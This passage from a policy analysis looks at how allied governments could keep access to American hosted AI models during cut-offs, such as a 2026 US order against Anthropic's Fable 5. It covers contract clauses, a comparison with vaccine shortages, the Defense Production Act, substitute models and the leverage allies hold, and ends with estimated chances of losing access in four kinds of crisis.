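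The arrangements are also not binding, and the Pentagon would decide whether to help an ally when its own forces might want the same chips. A supplier can reject a rated order if the customer will not accept its regular terms of sale, so a provider's restrictions on military use might still apply. Because the arrangements are between defence ministries, a hospital could not use them directly.

### Clauses an ally could ask for

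An ally with money to spend or something to trade could ask for much better terms than these. The table gives rough wording for six clauses and an estimate of what each would have done during the cut-off of 12 to 30 June 2026.

| Clause | Draft wording | Effect in the 18-day cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version run locally | The provider will install a named version of the model on computers in the customer's country that the customer controls. It will keep working without contact with the provider. | The installed version would have run throughout, but it would have been an older model |
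| Notice | The provider will give 180 days' notice before ending or reducing service. If an order makes that impossible, it will tell the customer at once and share the order if the law allows. | No extra time, since Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply; perhaps the text of the order four days sooner |
| Fallback model | The customer will have a second model, from another developer, that it has tested for the same work and can switch to within 24 hours. | Most work would have resumed within a day |
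| Reserved capacity | The supplier will hold a stated number of tokens per second for the customer and will not sell them to anyone else. | No effect on the order, but the fallback would have had room for the extra work |
| Escrow | A third party in the customer's country will hold the weights, and release them after seven days without service. | Release on 19 June, leaving about 11 days minus the time needed for installation |
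| Reciprocal supply | Each government will keep agreed supplies flowing to the other, and may suspend its own after five days if the other stops. | No direct effect, but possibly an earlier exemption |

The fallback is the best value of the six. The June order did not cover Anthropic's older models or any of OpenAI's, so a hospital that had already tested one of them could have switched quickly. A wider order might cover every American developer, so for its most important work an ally also needs an open-weight model or one from a company outside the United States. A hospital that uses AI to write letters might hardly notice the switch, but a power company using AI to look for flaws in its software would probably find fewer.

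Running a fixed version locally would have achieved little in June. Fable 5 was three days old when the order arrived, and almost nobody could have installed it by then. An ally would more likely have had something like Opus 4.8, which was still available online. The clause would be more useful in a longer or broader cut-off, or in a war that damages the cables to American data centres. It is expensive, because the ally has to pay for chips that may sit partly idle. The ally should ask for a new version perhaps every six months, and accept that Washington may stop one of those deliveries.

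Escrow is cheaper than running the model, but only if the ally already has suitable computers. The weights and the keys to decrypt them must both be in the ally's country before any order forbidding their export. If the keys are in California, sending them abroad could be an export that the order forbids. A developer would probably accept escrow more readily for last year's model than for its newest.

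The notice clause is mainly useful when a provider makes its own commercial decision. An ally should add a clause that bars the provider from reducing service at a government's request unless the law compels it to. In September, that clause would have given a paying customer a claim if its provider had voluntarily withheld a model at the White House's request. The provider should also have to disclose whether a government asked, so that the ally knows where to direct its objections.

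An ally should base the amount of capacity it reserves on the work it can't do without. NATO's peak of 300 billion tokens a month averages about 115,000 tokens a second. Reserving enough capacity for all of that with a second supplier would be expensive, and much of the work could wait 18 days. The reserved machines should preferably be in the ally's own country, with a supplier that doesn't depend on the first supplier's chips or cloud.

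Only governments can sign the reciprocal clause, since no company can promise what the Commerce Department will do. FEMA exempted Canada and Mexico ten days after its mask rule took effect, partly because Americans depended on workers and supplies from both countries. An exemption granted as quickly in June would have given an ally the models back about a week earlier. The ally must offer a supply that the United States would miss within days. Electricity for an American company's data centre qualifies, as Leicht suggests, but the ally should first check that its own hospitals are not using the same data centre.

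## Where vaccines are a guide to AI and where they are not

The vaccine disputes are a good guide to how governments act in a shortage, but a poor guide to security orders like the one against Anthropic. Vaccines and hosted models differ in six ways that affect how an ally loses access and how it can regain it.

| | Covid vaccines, 2020–21 | Hosted AI models, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does one user's share reduce another's? | Yes, until production caught up | Only when the provider's chips are full |
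| Can the supplier take it back after delivery? | No | Yes, at any time |
| Main motive for withholding | Too few doses | Security, and perhaps pressure on an ally |
| Speed of a cut-off | Days to weeks | Minutes to hours |
| Substitutes | Other vaccines, which were also scarce | Older models, competitors' models, open-weight models |
| What allies can withhold in return | Ingredients, masks, health workers | Chipmaking machines, memory, electricity, revenue |

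Once a country had its doses, the supplier's government could do nothing about them. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar point about fighter aircraft, which change little after delivery. It contrasts them with hosted models, where Washington and the provider can keep changing what the model does and who may use it. An AI customer therefore depends on the provider for every request.

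A provider can also restore a hosted model almost immediately. Anthropic had Fable 5 running again the day after the Commerce Department lifted its controls, but a country that missed a vaccine shipment in February 2021 had to wait for a factory to make more. AI cut-offs should therefore tend to be shorter than vaccine delays. They may also be more common, since officials have less reason to hesitate over a decision they can reverse within a day.

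### A provider with 100 units of capacity

Suppose an American provider can serve 100 units of requests. Its American customers normally use 60, and allied customers have contracts for the other 40. An emergency then raises American demand to 90 and total demand to 130. The provider or its government could divide the 100 units in several ways.

| Rule | American customers get | Allies get | Idle |
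|---|---|---|---|
| Equal proportions | 69 | 31 | 0 |
| Home first | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Contracts honoured | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Security ban on foreigners | 90 | 0 | 10 |

Under equal proportions, everyone gets about 77 per cent of what they want. The EU thought AstraZeneca should have divided its vaccine roughly this way. The United States put its own people first, which in this example cuts the allies' supply by three-quarters.

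With 30 more units, the provider could serve everybody, and the choice between the first three rules would no longer matter. Under a security ban, the extra units would just raise idle capacity from 10 to 40.

A contract for reserved capacity gives the allies 40 units instead of 10 if the provider honours it. But American customers would then go without a third of what they need, and their government would be under heavy pressure to intervene. The contract is most useful against a provider that wants to sell the allies' share to someone else. The allies also need something to trade to protect themselves against the home government.

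A tested fallback model helps allies much more in a security ban than in a shortage. If the ban covers only the newest model, the provider can use its 10 idle units of computing to run an older one for the allies. If the older model needs half as much computing per answer, they would get as many answers as 20 units would produce with the newest model. In a shortage, a competitor's model may be as busy as the one it would replace. A model running on the ally's own computers works in both cases.

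### Is capacity scarce enough?

AI computing capacity was tight in spring 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that customers had already booked all the rental capacity due to open before August or September. In May, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimated that the world's inference capacity was growing about 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold. The estimates of current capacity and demand covered very wide ranges. Nvidia's latest chips, which provide roughly 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power, could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second from a large model, depending mainly on the length of the requests. Demand was somewhere between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second.

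By late November the market had cooled. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX, which also rents out AI chips, had cut its price for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12. Anthropic had decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older chips. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that people who buy and sell computing time had a similar impression. JPMorgan expects AI chip shipments to rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027.

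Chips are still expensive. Rents for the B200, a common Blackwell chip, fell about 9 per cent in November but remained 48 per cent higher than in late August. The technology analyst Nick Patience cites a November survey in which 62 per cent of companies using Claude said that rate limits, capacity caps or plan allowances had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37 per cent for ChatGPT and 32 per cent for Gemini. Some of these customers had probably just used up a cheap plan, so the survey overstates the shortage. But the gap between Claude and Gemini suggests that one provider can be short of capacity while another has some to spare.

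A provider that runs short of chips may be able to rent more, because the leading AI companies don't use much of the world's AI computing power, as Epoch AI points out. It could also move some chips from training new models to answering requests. Vaccine makers had much less slack of this kind in early 2021.

The example's 30 per cent surge in total demand is also not very large for this industry. At Epoch AI's estimated growth rate, ordinary demand rises by that much about every six weeks. Providers already manage this growth through prices and quotas. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has cut quotas at peak hours, and expects a shortage to push everyday users towards smaller, cheaper models while the best ones go to customers who will pay more.

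Scarcity is a plausible reason for withholding AI in late 2026, but a much weaker one than it was for vaccines. A sudden surge in demand could still occupy all of a busy provider's chips within hours. An allied hospital would then be more likely to get slow answers, a higher price or a smaller model than to lose access altogether.

### Could the Defense Production Act reserve capacity?

The US government could use a priority-rated order to get its AI requests answered before anyone else's. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers this power well established and notes that officials already use it to buy software and IT services.

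Priority ratings alone would hurt allies less with AI than they did with vaccines. Suppose the extra 30 units of American demand in the example all come from rated government orders, and the provider divides the remaining 70 units among its other customers in proportion to their demand. Those customers want 100 units, so allies get 28. Without ratings, they would get 31. During the pandemic, the government bought nearly all the vaccine that Americans used, so priority for the government meant priority for the whole country, but most American users of AI are private customers with no rating. The effect on allies would be larger if many government contractors passed their ratings on to AI providers.

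To put all American users first, the president would probably need the Act's allocation power. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, found that the government had barely used this power since the Korean War, although FEMA's mask rule relied on it. The power requires a finding of scarcity, which would have been easier to defend in spring 2026 than in December, when some companies were trying to get rid of chips. In a war, a court might well accept the finding anyway.

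The Pentagon has threatened to use the Act against an AI company, but for a different purpose. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until that Friday to let the military use Claude without the company's restrictions. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), he threatened either to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk or to use the Act to force it to adapt its model. Claude was then the only AI model on the military's classified systems, and a defence official said, "we need them and we need them now".

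The dispute was about which uses Anthropic would permit, and nobody claimed the Pentagon was short of capacity. This made the government's legal position harder, because the Act's regulations normally let a company reject a rated order for something it does not supply. The government could argue that Claude without the contractual restrictions is the same product on different terms, but Anthropic could reply that it sells no such product to anyone. An order to retrain Claude would be even harder to defend. An order for more of the ordinary service, which is the kind that would affect allies, raises neither problem.

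Hegseth did not carry out this threat. On 27 February he declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026, *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*). The Pentagon gave itself a six-month transition period. The episode suggests that officials might threaten to use the Act in a crisis, and that a company could agree, before anyone issued an order, to serve Americans first.

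The Act's future is slightly uncertain. Most of its powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. A stopgap bill published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) extends the Act. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the stopgap became law in early September and funds the government until 11 December, so the extension probably ends that day too. Congress will probably renew the Act again, since the administration is using it for pipelines and power lines (Roll Call, *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects*, 2026).

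Congress may also narrow the Act. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April. It would make the Act harder to use in an ordinary trade dispute, though the president can declare a national emergency himself. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reported that two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, warned in February that using the Act against Anthropic would destroy the cross-party support the Act depends on.

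### What an ally could use instead

The simplest substitute is an older model or one from a competitor. For example, the European Commission could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber while it tried to get Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*.

If an order covered every American developer, an ally would need an open-weight model, and the best of these are not far behind the leading American models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the gap at about four months since January, slightly wider than in October 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K3 matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark when it came out in July, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. But Kimi K3 did much worse than the leading American models in the government hacking tests, and a lag of a few months matters most in cyber defence.

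A ministry that does not want a Chinese model has an American option. In October Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which it calls the most capable American open-weight model. It has 816 billion weights and can run on two Mac Studio desktop computers, according to *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026). Serving a whole hospital would take much more hardware, and Washington could try to stop Meta from publishing the next version.

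Several allies want frontier models of their own. CEPA reports that the EU had announced a plan to reduce its reliance on American chips, cloud services and models shortly before the June order, and that a Commission spokesman said the order "further underlines Europe's need for technological sovereignty". Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said his country would be making a mistake if it did not "build out and diversify", and that Macron promoted a joint French and Indian effort.

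Building such a model is very expensive, and developers must do it repeatedly to stay at the frontier. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. According to Chicago Policy Review, Europe has the wealth and the researchers, but lacks cheap energy, very large cloud companies and a single system for raising capital and buying the results. European and Canadian developers could probably supply a useful fallback within a year or two, but they are much less likely to replace the best American models by then.

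### What allies could withhold

American AI companies depend heavily on allied and friendly suppliers. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, as Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* notes. SK Hynix and Samsung, two of the three main makers of the memory in those chips, are South Korean. Epoch AI calculates that moving data in and out of memory usually limits how fast a chip can generate an answer, so memory matters a lot for hosted models.

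This is potentially more leverage than the EU and Britain had over each other in 2021, but much of it would take longer to have an effect. Losing British lipids would probably have disrupted a vaccine factory within weeks, while chips already in data centres keep working for years. If the Netherlands stopped exporting chipmaking machines, the main effect would be fewer new chips a year or more later. Refusing to service machines chipmakers already have would hurt sooner. If South Korea stopped shipping memory, the supply of new AI chips might fall within months.

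The ally would also hurt itself, because fewer chips mean less computing capacity for everyone, including allied customers, and Dutch and Korean companies would lose some of their biggest buyers. Washington is also trying to weaken the ally's leverage. CEPA describes a bill to extend American restrictions on Dutch and Japanese lithography machines, and Chicago Policy Review argues that the more America depends on a foreign supplier, the harder it will try to develop a domestic one.

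This leverage is therefore poorly suited to the first week of an emergency, and allies should use it to negotiate access before a crisis or to end a long dispute.

### Do cut-offs drive customers away?

Washington has a strong reason to avoid cut-offs if they drive foreign customers away from American companies, and there is some evidence that they do. After the June order, Alex Stamos, the security chief of the software company Corridor, said that companies were rushing to sign backup contracts for open-weight models from outside the United States. Tom's Hardware reported that France cited the order when it announced that it would replace the American data company Palantir with a domestic supplier. A backup contract costs the American provider little at first, but it makes it much easier for the customer to leave if there is another cut-off.

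The opposing argument is that allies complain but have no better alternative. The EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica in late June, while Fable and Mythos were still switched off, and the Commission kept asking Anthropic for Mythos. Chicago Policy Review argues that turning to Chinese AI would make Europe's dependence deeper and harder to contest. Investors don't seem to have expected foreign customers to leave either. Patience reports that Anthropic sold shares in November at a valuation of nearly $1.5 trillion.

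Both arguments are partly right, because customers can move some of their work without moving all of it. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, told Axios that governments had decided to work with American companies where they could and "build around what we can't". If that continues, American companies will lose the routine work that other models do well enough, and keep the work that needs the best model. An official deciding in the middle of a crisis whether to cut off foreigners would probably give this loss little weight, because it would come over years and fall on the companies. The loss would matter more if open-weight models caught up with the best models, because allies could then leave quickly.

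### Four crises

The chances below are for a crisis in 2027, and for at least one close American ally. They are rough judgements based on a few cases.

| Crisis | Newest model arrives late, weakened or restricted | Ally loses a model it already uses for a week or more |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber emergency | 80% | 25% |
| War involving the United States | 80% | 20% |
| Pandemic | 25% | 5% |
| Dispute between the United States and an ally | 50% | 10% |

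In a cyber emergency, attackers might use AI to break into power grids in several countries at once. In 2026 the US government several times limited access to models that were good at hacking, even though there was no such emergency, so it would very probably do so again in one. Officials would want American defenders to have the newest model first. A full cut-off is less likely, because allied defenders fix flaws in software that Americans use too. If investigators traced the attacks to a stolen or jailbroken American model, the chance of a cut-off would rise to perhaps one in two. An ally would be best protected if its agencies were already approved users and had tested a fallback.

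A war could create both a real shortage and a security motive for withholding access. If the United States were fighting over Taiwan, TSMC's chips might stop arriving just as the American military's demand for AI jumped. The government would then probably issue rated orders, and the president might also use the allocation power. Allies fighting alongside American forces would probably keep most of their access, since they would be sharing plans and networks. Allies that stayed out would probably wait behind American users, much as Canada waited for vaccine in early 2021. Reserved capacity on an ally's own soil would be more useful in a war than in the other three crises.

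A pandemic is the crisis that looks most like the vaccine case, but it is also the least likely to make a government withhold AI. Hospitals and laboratories would send more requests, but probably not enough to fill the providers' chips, and the US government would have no obvious reason to see allied doctors as a threat. The main exception is a pandemic that officials suspect was engineered. They might ask providers to block more biology questions, and foreign vaccine researchers could wait longer than American ones for an exemption. An ally would still be much more likely to run short of vaccine than of AI.

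In a dispute over trade or defence spending, the home government would have no emergency to cite, so it would probably choose a measure it could deny, such as leaving an ally's agencies off a list of trusted partners or delaying their applications. The limits on Starshield in October show that an official may go further and restrict a service that an ally is already using. A full cut-off would also hit American companies with offices in the allied country, which would object strongly. If the dispute were between two importing countries, neither could switch off an American model, but one might host the data centre that serves both and could order it to serve local users first.
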